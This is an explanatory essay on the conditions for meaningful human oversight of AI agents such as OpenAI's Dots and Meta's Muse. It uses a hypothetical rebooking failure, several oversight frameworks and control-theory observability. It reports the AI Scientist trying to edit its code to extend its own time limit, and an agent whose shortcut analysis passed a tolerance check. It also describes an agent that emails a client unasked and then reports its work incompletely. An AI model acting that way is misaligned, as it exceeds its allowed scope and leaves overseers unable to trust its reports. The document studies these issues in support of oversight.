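# Conditions for meaningful human oversight of AI agents that act for users

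## Agents that act for a user and the parties involved

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program that reads and produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. People now use agents to send email, edit files, run commands on computers and spend money. Since September 2026 both OpenAI and Meta have offered personal agents to consumers. Human oversight of an agent means supervising it so that somebody can recognise a harmful action and prevent it or repair the harm. How well anyone can do this depends on the overseer's skill and attention, on how the agent gets from an instruction to a result, and on which people and companies can see the steps in between.

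### From instruction to effect

A chatbot returns an answer and a person decides what to do with it, so a wrong answer changes nothing outside the conversation until someone acts on it. An agent can act itself. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, trace the difference to two capabilities. An agent can turn a goal stated in plain language into a plan of several steps, and it can act on that plan through its connections to other software. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world towards long-term goals, and the less a human intervenes or specifies how to reach them. The same email assistant is close to a chatbot if it only drafts messages for its user to send, but is an agent if it has permission to send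 them itself.

In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advertises its personal agents, Dots, with an everyday example. A Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The goal is to get money back if the price falls. The model turns that goal into a plan to look up the current price, read the policy, ask the user, and file the request. For the first step, the model writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names an operation and its details (open this product page, say). Ordinary software around the model executes the call and returns the page's contents to the model as new text, which the model uses to choose the next call. The agent only reads information until the last call, which causes the shop's system to open a refund claim in the user's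 name.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the same loop in general terms: infer a next step, invoke a tool, observe the result, and condition the next step on that observation. They call the software around the model the harness. It holds the agent's memory, handles passwords, sets limits, shows any requests for approval and determines when the loop ends. The record of the loop, with its messages, tool calls and results, is the trace. For Zhu and Cai the thing to study is a configured system, which they write as

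S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which the agent acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The notation makes a practical point. Someone who knows only which model an agent uses knows rather little about what it can do, because the same model with read-only access to a mailbox and with the right to send from it makes two different systems.

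The kind of tool an agent uses also affects how easily a service can check its requests. Some services offer a typed interface for software, in which each call names an operation and its arguments. The service can then check who is calling, reject malformed requests and record what the caller asked for. Where no such interface exists, an agent can operate the web page with a mouse and keyboard as a person would, but those checks are then harder to apply.

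### The goal-plan-execution gap

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what the agent does. The gap can arise when the model turns the goal into a plan, since it may misread the user's intent or fill in missing details with a wrong assumption. It can also arise when the agent carries out the plan, since the agent may lose context, mishandle an unusual case or run into a tool that fails. Because the agent revises its plan as results come in, an execution error can also affect the planning, and later steps may then be sensible responses to false information.

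Passi and Singh argue that the user of an agent delegates both action and discretion, meaning the judgment about what procedure to follow. A driver who relies on a seatbelt delegates only an action, which the belt can perform in only one way. A user could close most of the gap by specifying every step, but she would then have done much of the work herself.

Their example of a departure in execution is the AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Users could cap the time an experiment took. When experiments ran over the cap during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiment run faster. The system is old for this field, and such failures are rarer in better agents. Passi and Singh expect them never to disappear entirely, and the companies selling agents do not promise otherwise.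 Meta, for example, concedes that its agent "can and will still make mistakes".

The definition does not quite capture a further difficulty. The gap starts from the goal as the user states it, and people state goals badly. "Rebook my trip" leaves out which trip, at what price, and whether to tell anyone else. A human assistant would know some of this and ask about the rest. An agent may also ask, but if it does not, it has to decide these points itself, and the user may never learn that there was a choice.

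### User, provider, deploying organisation and service

The *user* is the person who gives the agent its task and for whom it acts. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model or the agent product. The *deploying organisation* makes the agent available to users. A *service* is an outside system that the agent acts on, such as a bank, a mailbox or a shop. An agent can also affect people who have none of these roles, such as the recipient of an email it wrote. Zhu and Cai deliberately distinguish these people from the user. Affected people have delegated nothing and operate nothing, so they need their own ways to find out what happened, contest it and get a remedy.

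With a consumer agent, the provider and the deploying organisation are the same company. OpenAI makes Dots and offers them directly to subscribers, and Meta does the same with its agent, Muse. At work they are usually different, because an employer buys access from a provider and the employer's administrators set the terms on which staff may use the product. When OpenAI launched agents for teams in 2026, it gave administrators controls over who may create and share agents and which tools the agents may use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. Administrators can also analyse usage, manage permissions and adjust limits, as OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* sets out.

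An employer can become the deploying organisation for an agent it never chose. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that, starting November 18, 2026, Dots became available by default in eligible company workspaces unless an administrator opted out.

The split affects who can see what an agent does. Chan and colleagues observe that the deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, whereas a service can see only the outputs that concern it. By "deployer" they mean the entity that operates the system and serves it to users. An employer that buys a finished product operates little of the system, so it sees only what the provider's administrative tools show and what passes through its own systems.

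### What Dots and Muse can do

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its higher subscription tier and opened them to the cheaper Plus tier on December 2. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes the move as competition with Meta. A Dot keeps working between conversations. At the launch, OpenAI told the press that it can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). According to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, it can sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored, and US subscribers can let it buy things, though they must approve each purchase. The user chooses what a Dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

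Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, at first only in the United States. *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (Bell, 2026) reports that Muse can shop, send email and plan trips. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) adds that it can telephone customer service for its user, and mentions experts' worries about privacy. Muse works out its own plan for a request and proceeds once the user authorises it. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Meta engineer Tarek Sheasha writes that the agent never sees the user's real passwords, and that a separate component called Sentinel, which the agent cannot override, stands between it and the outside world. Muse can also write its own connectors to services for which Meta has built none, so the services it can reach can change after its user sets it up.

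Both products could therefore take on a request to rebook a flight. Both also require some form of approval before the agent takes at least some consequential actions, and how much protection that gives depends on people as much as on software.

### Where an agent runs and whose account it uses

The machine on which an agent's actions run is distinct from the account through which it acts, though the two are easily confused. The machine may be a server in the provider's cloud, a computer owned by the user's employer, or the user's own laptop or phone. An agent whose actions run on the user's own device is a *local agent*, even if its model runs in a data centre. The account may be the user's personal one, one issued by her employer, or the agent's own.

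Where an agent runs and whose account it uses vary independently. A Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud but can send email from the user's own mailbox. A Dot has its own Linux computer in the cloud and at first can reach nothing else. *OpenAI's Dots*, an early hands-on account by Voorhees, describes how the Dot asked for access to more tools as his tasks required them, and how he could then let it use his Mac too. Once he did, the agent was working on both OpenAI's machine and his. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will also soon get their own email addresses, which adds a third kind of account to the user's private and work ones.

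Who can keep a trace of an agent's actions depends largely on which machine the agent runs on. Normally the provider can do so on a cloud machine and the employer on a company computer, while on a personal laptop perhaps only the user can. A cloud provider may also give up its access to the user's data. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Meta plans a version of Muse's virtual machine that would hide the user's data from Meta itself.

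The account determines which service records the effect and under whose name. If an agent cancels a flight while logged in as a customer, the airline's records show a cancellation by that customer. Whether they also show that software did it depends on the product. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since retired, cryptographically signed every web request it made, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Websites that checked for the signature could tell that a request came from an agent, but to other websites it might have looked like a request from an ordinary Chrome browser.

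### A rebooking that goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, a consultant's firm buys an AI agent from a software company and offers it to its staff. The software company is the provider, and the firm is the deploying organisation. The consultant installs the agent on her own laptop, where its actions run, while the model runs in the provider's cloud. She gives the agent access to her work email, her airline account and her personal credit card.

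She has two flights booked for the following week, one to Madrid on Tuesday for a workshop with a client and one to Oslo on Thursday for a conference. The organisers move the conference to Friday. She types, "The conference is now on Friday, please rebook my trip", and goes into a meeting.

The agent plans to find the booking, cancel it, buy a seat for the new date and tell anyone who was expecting her. Most of this is reasonable, although she never asked it to tell anyone. The airline account lists two bookings, and the agent cancels the first, which is her flight to Madrid. It then buys a Friday seat to Oslo with her card. It searches her mail for whoever was expecting her on the date of the cancelled flight, finds the client, and writes from her work address that she is sorry but will not attend. Finally, it tells her that she is now booked to Oslo on Friday. This is true, but she also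 still has a Thursday seat to Oslo and no longer has a flight to Madrid.

This example shows both halves of the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent made an execution error when it cancelled the wrong booking. The email came from an assumption in the plan, and would have been harmless, perhaps even welcome, if the agent had picked the right flight.

| Step | The consultant | The provider | Her firm | Others |
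|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gives the instruction | Wrote it | Received it as input to the model | No | No one |
| The agent picks the Madrid booking | Only from the trace | From the model's output | No | No one |
| It cancels the flight | From the trace, or the airline's notice to her private mailbox | From the tool call and its result | No | The airline |
| It buys a seat to Oslo | From the trace, or an alert from her card issuer | From the tool call and its result | No | The airline and the card issuer |
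| It emails the client | From the trace, or her "sent" folder | From the tool call and its result | From the copy on its mail server | The client |
| It reports that the trip is rebooked | Read it after her meeting | From the model's output | No | No one |

The table lists who could have known of each step, whether or not they did. The provider's column looks complete because every result goes back to the model, which runs on the provider's machines. But Chan and colleagues point out that a provider may choose not to collect or store such data, to protect users' privacy. Even if it does, nobody there is likely to be reading it as the agent works. The firm's column is nearly empty because the laptop, the airline account and the card are all outside its systems, even though it made the agent available and its name is on the email. This problem becomes acute when staff use agents on personal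 devices.

A party can also know that a step took place without knowing that it was a mistake. The airline saw a logged-in customer cancel a flight, which is routine. The client received a polite apology from the consultant's usual address, and the firm's mail server stored a copy that looked like any other message. Only the consultant knew which trip she had meant, and she was in a meeting. Unless she opens the trace, the airline's notice or her "sent" folder, she may well not find out until the client replies that they are sorry she can't come.

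## What makes human oversight meaningful

The consultant in the rebooking example was in charge of her agent the whole time and could have stopped it by closing her laptop, but she was in a meeting and didn't know anything was going wrong. Researchers who study human oversight have tried to specify what an overseer in her position lacks. They agree on much of it but differ on whether to judge oversight by what the overseer can do or by how much harm she prevents.

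### Oversight and its neighbours

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) defines human oversight as supervision of a system by one or more people, who usually have the authority to change its behavior or its effects. These people might interrupt a run, reverse a bad decision, or adjust the settings to improve the next run. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt et al.), a report on a 2025 research seminar, adds that the purpose of monitoring and intervening is to reduce risk.

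Oversight is *meaningful* when the person can recognise a harmful action and prevent it or repair the harm. (Many writers say "effective" instead, and Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms.) It is *nominal* when it exists in a policy or an interface but lacks what the person would need to change the outcome. Passi and Singh give a pause button, an approval prompt and a progress report as typical forms of nominal oversight. All three can also be part of meaningful oversight, so buyers can rarely tell from a product description which kind they are getting.

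A person "in the loop" approves a system's output before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" watches and steps in if necessary. These terms describe only the person's position, and someone can hold either position without understanding what the system is doing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions an operator whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. This operator is in the loop but exercises no judgment. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission for consequential actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh quote this line as an example of the belief that putting a person in the loop is enough.

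Control is the power to make a difference, and someone can have it without overseeing anything. A user who caps an agent's spending at $200 and never looks again has limited the damage without supervising the agent. Transparency supplies information, but that information may sit in a log that nobody reads. Participants in the seminar that Langer and colleagues describe similarly regarded training, design and organisational conditions as things that enable oversight, not as oversight itself.

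Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. A manager can be accountable for an agent he has never observed, so people can be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent.

### Before, during and after a run

Passi and Singh divide oversight by when it happens. *Steering* comes before the agent starts. The user sets limits, such as which folders the agent may open and which actions need her approval, and gives guidance, for instance by going through the plan with it. *Monitoring* happens while the agent works, and *auditing* after it has finished.

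Even experts find it hard to decide how much to steer an agent. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers who were testing agents argued about how much of the scientific method to write into the instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to supply the method and exposed its wrong assumptions. Full instructions risked doing the interesting part of the work for it. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the sparse version, but the full version cost more to run. Users face a similar choice. If the consultant had typed "move Thursday's Oslo flight to Friday, leave everything else alone and email nobody", she would probably have avoided both mistakes, but she would have had to anticipate them.

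Monitoring requires less foresight but more attention, because the overseer has to make sense of the agent's steps while it takes new ones. In the rebooking, the best time to step in was before the agent cancelled the Madrid flight. The next best was before it wrote to the client, which it may have done only seconds later.

Auditing can be thorough, but it happens after the agent has done the work, and it is easy to do badly. The same laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average the speed of each fly and then average across the flies. Instead, the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance and counted as correct. The researchers discovered the substitution only when they reviewed how the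 agent had reached its answer.

Not everyone would count steering as oversight. Langer and colleagues say oversight typically happens while a system runs, whereas Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, allow that it can also happen when people design a system or inspect it afterwards. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it matters for fast agents. If an agent finishes its task in a minute, limits set beforehand may provide most of the protection. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several agents interact, and that these systems may also need guardrails set before deployment. Steering reduces the number of things that can go wrong, but someone still has to notice the rest, and nobody can recognise a harmful action before the agent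 has at least proposed it.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or to its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
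- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the courses of action open to her, and then carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: she intends to reduce the risk, while giving the interests of users and others their due weight.

An overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four. On this account the first three are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so the authors can shorten the theory to a formula:

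effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions.

One way to test whether each condition is necessary is to remove it from an otherwise good overseer. Suppose the firm had asked a colleague to supervise the agent during the consultant's meeting. He has her diary, so he knows that Madrid and Oslo are separate trips. He sees each step before it takes effect and can block it. He is rested, and he wants her travel to work out. When the agent proposes to cancel the Tuesday flight, he blocks the step and directs the agent to the right booking.

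A user who has a pause button but sees only the word "working" on the screen has no reason to press it at one moment rather than another, so he could press it at the right moment only by luck. A partial view is a harder case. If he can see that the agent is about to cancel a flight but cannot see the diary, he cannot tell whether it is the right flight, but he can pause the agent and ask. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, and here it is enough for him to know what information he is missing, provided that waiting does little harm.

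An overseer needs the causal power to change what the agent does. If the colleague could see everything but had no stop button, he could watch the agent cancel the Madrid flight and write to the client but do nothing about either. He would be no better off with what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An option that is merely unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as real. Causal power is also not quite the same as authority, since the colleague may have no permission to interfere and still be able to shut the consultant's laptop. But a person without permission will probably hesitate, and with a fast agent even a short hesitation may be too long.

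The third condition is self-control. Suppose the colleague is at the end of a double shift. He reads the request, sees that it concerns the Madrid flight, and clicks "approve" anyway, because he has clicked "approve" two hundred times that day. He had the information and the power, but he did not act on his own judgment. In practice exhaustion would also dull his perception, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that someone who lacks self-control may fail to meet the other conditions too. They describe a job monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Replacing the overseer would not help, because the problem is the job itself. Acting on reflex does not rule out self-control. In their view, a worker who slams the stop button just before a robot would injure someone has made a real decision.

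Finally, suppose the firm pays the colleague for each request he clears. He sees the error and could block it, but that would take ten minutes of unpaid work, so he lets it through. Payment by volume makes the fourth condition less likely to hold but doesn't rule it out, because a conscientious reviewer might block the request and accept the loss. Gaube and colleagues say that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance can undermine oversight. Requiring overseers to justify their decisions can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it in cases they would find hard to explain. The overseer's motive does not have to be noble, though, since a reviewer who blocks harmful actions only because he is afraid of losing his job still intends to block them.

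Overseers' intentions also depend on what the work is like. Faas and colleagues asked twelve people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to check how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system decided, and a feeling that they contributed something. A workshop with twelve people cannot show how common these reactions are, but many approval prompts put users in a similar position.

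In each of these cases someone might still prevent the harm by luck, but Sterz and colleagues are concerned with preventing it reliably, and all four conditions do seem necessary for that. It is nearly true by definition that a person who meets them all can avert the risk, because the definitions require "sufficient" knowledge and a "sufficient" causal connection. The list is therefore better suited to finding what an arrangement lacks than to certifying that it is complete.

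### What the overseer can do and what she achieves

Passi and Singh, who write specifically about agents, give a different set of four conditions. An overseer needs *knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, *observation* of what it is doing, *control* over what it may do, and timely *intervention* when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, but in the agents they have studied, builders most often concentrate on intervention, and sometimes on control, and neglect knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, and partly because the market rewards agents for finishing tasks smoothly. If they are right, oversight in ordinary products will tend to be nominal unless someone makes an effort to improve it.

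Gaube and colleagues build on the earlier paper by Sterz and colleagues, and two people co-wrote both papers. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone has to assign it, and they expect organisations to distribute it among several people. To monitor well, overseers must have the right information, detect what is relevant in it and interpret it correctly. To intervene well, they must be capable of acting, and a suitable action must be feasible at that moment.

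The three frameworks match roughly as follows.

| Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation | Available information, which the overseer detects and interprets |
| Causal power | Control and intervention | Authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible |
| Self-control | No separate component | Attention, as part of detecting information |
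| Fitting intentions | No separate component | Willingness, as part of being capable of acting |

The middle column has two gaps because Passi and Singh hold organisations responsible for oversight and do not want to make it a test of the individual user. They therefore deal with tired or overloaded people in their advice to organisations, which they say should set aside time, training and staff for the work. This is sensible for a firm with a compliance department, but less helpful for a person who uses a consumer agent at home, where no one else will notice that she is tired.

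Gaube and colleagues also differ from the other two in how they judge success. They assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas Sterz and colleagues ask whether the overseer has what she needs. The two standards usually agree, but they give different results for a capable overseer of an agent that never errs. Sterz and colleagues would consider her effective because she meets all four conditions and would have caught any mistake. By Gaube and colleagues' standard, however, she has prevented no harm, and she has caused a little if she occasionally blocks a correct action.

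An agent that "never errs" may only have a clean record, and could still make a mistake tomorrow. Its overseer then does lower the likelihood of harm, although nobody could tell this from the record. If the agent really cannot err, there is no risk left to reduce, and her ability to oversee it, though real, serves no purpose. By contrast, an overseer who understands nothing and pauses the agent at random will occasionally prevent some harm, and might even look effective over a short record.

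When errors are rare, the record of harm is weak evidence of how well the overseer catches them. A firm would learn more by planting errors in a simulated run and counting how many the overseer catches. It would also have to repeat the test, because an overseer's ability can decline while working with a reliable agent. Passi and Singh point out that a reliable agent may be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, since people become complacent. Gaube and colleagues add that people who stop doing a task themselves can lose the expertise to judge it.

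### Meaningful human control

The word "meaningful" came to this field from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments had demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one that would also cover self-driving cars and other civilian systems. They borrowed from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. When someone acts through a machine, the machine becomes part of that process. This gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

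The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is whether it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but was found to be tracking snow in the background rather than any property of the animals. The rebooking agent may have had the same defect. If it picked the Madrid flight only because that booking was first on the list, it would have cancelled the right flight had the order been reversed, but it still would not have been tracking the consultant's reasons.

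The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold her answerable for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know the limits of a weapon but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition in this case, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. With an agent, the provider's engineers and the user could easily be divided in the same way.

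Control in this sense does not require anyone to be watching. A commander might keep control of a weapon with no operator at the moment of attack if people deploy it only where it will behave as intended. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists can remain under control if the road has separate lanes. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. Control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and surroundings, and oversight is one way to achieve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system that has to track reasons. If an agent fails this condition because it sometimes misreads its user, adding a colleague who catches the misreadings could therefore allow the system to meet it.

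### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green raised a more basic doubt in 2022, after studying 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. As Sterz and colleagues present his criticism, there is little evidence that people can do what oversight policies require. They accept a system's mistakes and overrule its correct decisions. Merely requiring a person to be present may then make things worse by lending legitimacy to a flawed system that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Organisations also often introduce such systems to improve on human judgment, and then appoint the same humans to check them.

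The argument applies fairly directly to agents. A provider that adds an approval prompt can present its product as supervised and, if something goes wrong, point out that the user clicked "yes".

One reply is that regulators and buyers can require evidence that oversight works. Green's own proposal would require evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do it, and would shift more of the burden to institutions. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed, since some studies found that human operators did catch the errors of automated systems, and they warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has clearly defined it. Participants in a seminar reported by Langer and colleagues listed possible measures, such as how many faulty outputs overseers detect and override, how long they take to resolve a problem, and how well the AI system performs with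 and without them. The last measure addresses Green's complaint most directly, because it shows whether the overseer makes any difference to the results.

This kind of proof is hard to get. Gaube and colleagues concede that the criteria in oversight rules are difficult to turn into tests. People who know they are being tested probably pay more attention than usual, and disasters are too rare to provide much data. Even so, Green's argument seems much stronger against rules that require a person's presence than against rules that require a demonstrated result. Some systems may fail to meet that requirement. If a firm plants errors and its overseers miss half of them, it should narrow the agent's permissions or not use it for that task.

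### Degrees and teams

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. An overseer is effective if she is effective enough for the context, and they leave open how much that is. A critic could object that "meaningful" then sets no threshold and that any firm can declare its own arrangement sufficient. Langer and colleagues report that the legal working group at the seminar conceded part of this, accepting that any threshold needs a value judgment that legal criteria alone cannot supply. Still, such a judgment can be good or bad. A quick glance may be enough for a draft that the user can delete, but it is far too little for a bank transfer that she cannot reverse.

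Averaging the conditions would also be a mistake, because an overseer who sees nothing cannot make up for it with an excellent stop button. Once she meets every condition to some degree, one can partly substitute for another, as when the colleague without the diary paused the agent and asked.

The other objection is that a team may meet the conditions even when none of its members does so alone. Gaube and colleagues expect this to be normal. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects individual AI readings of scans, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many readings, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions, but for simplicity their definition excludes groups that meet them only jointly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are stricter, since they want at least one person to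 have both the understanding and the responsibility.

The objection is correct as far as preventing harm goes. If one employee sees every action but cannot stop the agent, and another can stop it but sees nothing, a phone call between them is enough, provided it comes in time and the second employee believes the first. A single overseer who meets all four conditions needs no such call. In the rebooking, the consultant, the provider and the client had enough information between them to see the mistake, but nobody was responsible for combining it. Appointing overseers does not fully solve this problem. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, with each perhaps assuming that the other was checking.

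## What an overseer must be able to see

An overseer rarely sees an agent's actions directly. She has to infer them from evidence such as a bank balance, a list of steps or a message from the agent. If that evidence looks the same whether or not something went wrong, even a rested, well-meaning overseer with a working stop button cannot tell when to press it. Engineers have had an exact test for this problem since the early 1960s.

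### Observability in control theory

In control theory, the *state* of a system is the quantities that describe its condition at a given moment, and its *outputs* are what someone outside can measure. A system is *observable* if measuring its outputs over some period is enough to determine its state. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea for linear systems, whose outputs are weighted sums of the quantities inside them.

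Suppose an agent manages two bank accounts for its user, one holding 1,000 euros and the other 500, and the overseer's screen shows only the total, 1,500. If the agent moves 400 euros from the first account to the second, the balances become 600 and 900, but the total stays the same. The screen is accurate and up to date, yet the overseer cannot tell from it that the transfer happened, however closely she watches.

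In symbols, the system is

x(t + 1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t),

where x holds the two balances and y is the reading. Balances do not change on their own in this example, so A is the identity matrix, and C = (1 1) because the screen adds the balances together. The test for observability stacks C on top of CA (semicolons separate the rows):

O = (C ; CA) = (1 1 ; 1 1).

Each row of the matrix corresponds to one more reading, and the *rank* is the number of independent rows. With two unknown balances, the overseer needs rank 2. The second row repeats the first, so the rank is 1, and looking at the screen again tomorrow adds no information. For a single output, a University of Illinois course teaches the equivalent test that O must be invertible.

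The test also shows what she cannot see. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define an unobservable state as one whose outputs are indistinguishable from those of the zero state. If one account is 400 euros in credit and the other is overdrawn by 400, the total is zero, as it would be if both were empty. The agent's transfer changed the balances by −400 and +400, so it is invisible on this screen, as is a transfer of any other size between the two accounts.

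Showing the overseer the first account's balance as well as the total restores observability. C gains a second row, (1 0), and the rank rises to 2. She now sees a total of 1,500 and a first balance of 600, so she can subtract to find that the other account holds 900. A second copy of the total would not have helped her work out either balance.

The overseer can also get the missing information by waiting. Suppose the first account pays 2% interest once a year and the second pays none. The rows of O are then (1 1) and (1.02 1), which are independent, so the system is observable from the total alone. The total is 1,500 euros after the transfer and will be 1,512 a year later, and from these two readings the overseer can calculate that the first account held 600. Lecture notes from syscop describe a similar pair of hidden quantities, which an observer can separate only by watching for a while,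 and only if they change at different rates. This is enough for observability in the engineering sense, but an overseer who has to wait a year for the second reading can't use it to stop the transfer.

### From bank accounts to agents

The mathematics does not fully carry over to agents, because the standard definition assumes that the observer knows the system's inputs, meaning whatever anyone does to it from outside. Here the inputs are the agent's transfers, which are usually what an overseer is trying to find out. She can therefore learn the state of the accounts at each reading from two balances, but not everything that happened between readings. If the agent sends 400 euros across and back between two readings, she will see no change.

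No one can write down a matrix for a mailbox or an airline account either, so for agents, observability is the degree to which an overseer can work out what the agent did, and to what effect, from the evidence available. The reasoning behind the rank test is still useful. One can take a harmful course of events and the harmless one it resembles, and ask whether the overseer's evidence would differ. In the rebooking example, the agent cancelled the wrong flight and told the consultant that she was now booked to Oslo on Friday. It could have written the same message if it had cancelled the right flight, so she could not have discovered the mistake from that message.

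An overseer also does not have to see everything. Engineers sometimes require only *functional observability*, a weaker property that holds when the outputs determine some chosen function of the state. If the user of the two accounts cares only that no money leaves them, her overseer needs to see only the total, but that is not enough if the user pays rent from the first account. What an overseer must see therefore depends on which harms she is supposed to prevent, and someone has to decide this before choosing what to show her.

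### Logging, transparency and explainability

People often use three other words for roughly the same thing, and each of them can be present when observability is absent.

Logging, the recording of events, is neither sufficient nor necessary for observation. If a bank logged only the total of two accounts every second for a year, the overseer would have more than 31 million entries but no information about a transfer between the accounts, because a transfer doesn't change the total. If she can look at both accounts herself, she may be able to observe the transfer without a log.

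Transparency, in the definition Passi and Singh adopt, means giving people the information they need to understand what a system can do, what its limits are, how it works and how to use or control its outputs. A provider can publish all of this, including how often its agent makes mistakes, and a user may still not know what her own agent did at a particular time.

Explainability concerns the reasons for an agent's actions. If an agent explains, "I moved money to cover the rent," the overseer may have no way to confirm that the transfer happened. A bank statement would show that 400 euros moved, though not why. She would often like to have both, but if she can have only one, she should probably choose the statement, because once she knows about a transfer she can ask the reason for it.

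### What a record of an action contains

An overseer who sees both balances still does not know who moved the money or whether the user had asked for it. A usable record of an action must include what was done and to what, which agent did it, who authorized it, what information the agent acted on, and what effect it had. The table shows this record for two steps of the rebooking.

| Question | The cancelled flight | The email to the client |
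|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Cancelled a booking | Sent a message |
| To what? | Tuesday's flight to Madrid, for the workshop | The client's inbox |
| Which agent was it? | The one her firm supplied, with its version and the number of this run | The same |
| On whose authority? | The consultant's instruction: "The conference is now on Friday, please rebook my trip" | Her earlier grant of access to her mailbox; she had not asked it to write to anyone |
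| On what information? | The airline's list of two bookings, with Madrid first | Her mail about Tuesday, and the cancellation it had just made |
| With what effect? | She has no flight to Madrid and still has a Thursday seat to Oslo | The client no longer expects her |

The entries on authority distinguish instructions from access, which a simple log would not do. The consultant gave an instruction that the agent misapplied when it cancelled the flight. For the email, she gave the agent access but no instruction. A log that recorded both steps as "user authorised" would be accurate in a sense, but it would hide the missing instruction, which is the more interesting problem.

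Knowing what information the agent had matters most for correcting its mistakes. If the agent cancelled the wrong flight because it took the first booking on the list, the user can tell it to check dates next time. If the airline's page had listed the conference under the wrong booking, the same advice would not help. The overseer can tell these cases apart only if the record includes what the agent had read when it acted.

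Evidence of an action's effect has to come from the service, since a request to cancel a flight may fail or succeed only in part. Zhu and Cai therefore call an agent's work verifiable only if someone can check its success, compliance with policy and important side effects using evidence other than the model's own account. How easy this is depends on the agent's tools as well as its ability. They suggest that a narrow coding agent, whose work a user can check with tests and a list of changed lines, may be more verifiable than a stronger general agent that navigates an account by looking at the screen.

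Someone can find the mistake only by comparing the second row of the table with the fourth and noticing that the consultant asked about a conference but the agent cancelled a flight to a workshop. The cancellation looks routine by itself because people cancel flights to Madrid every day.

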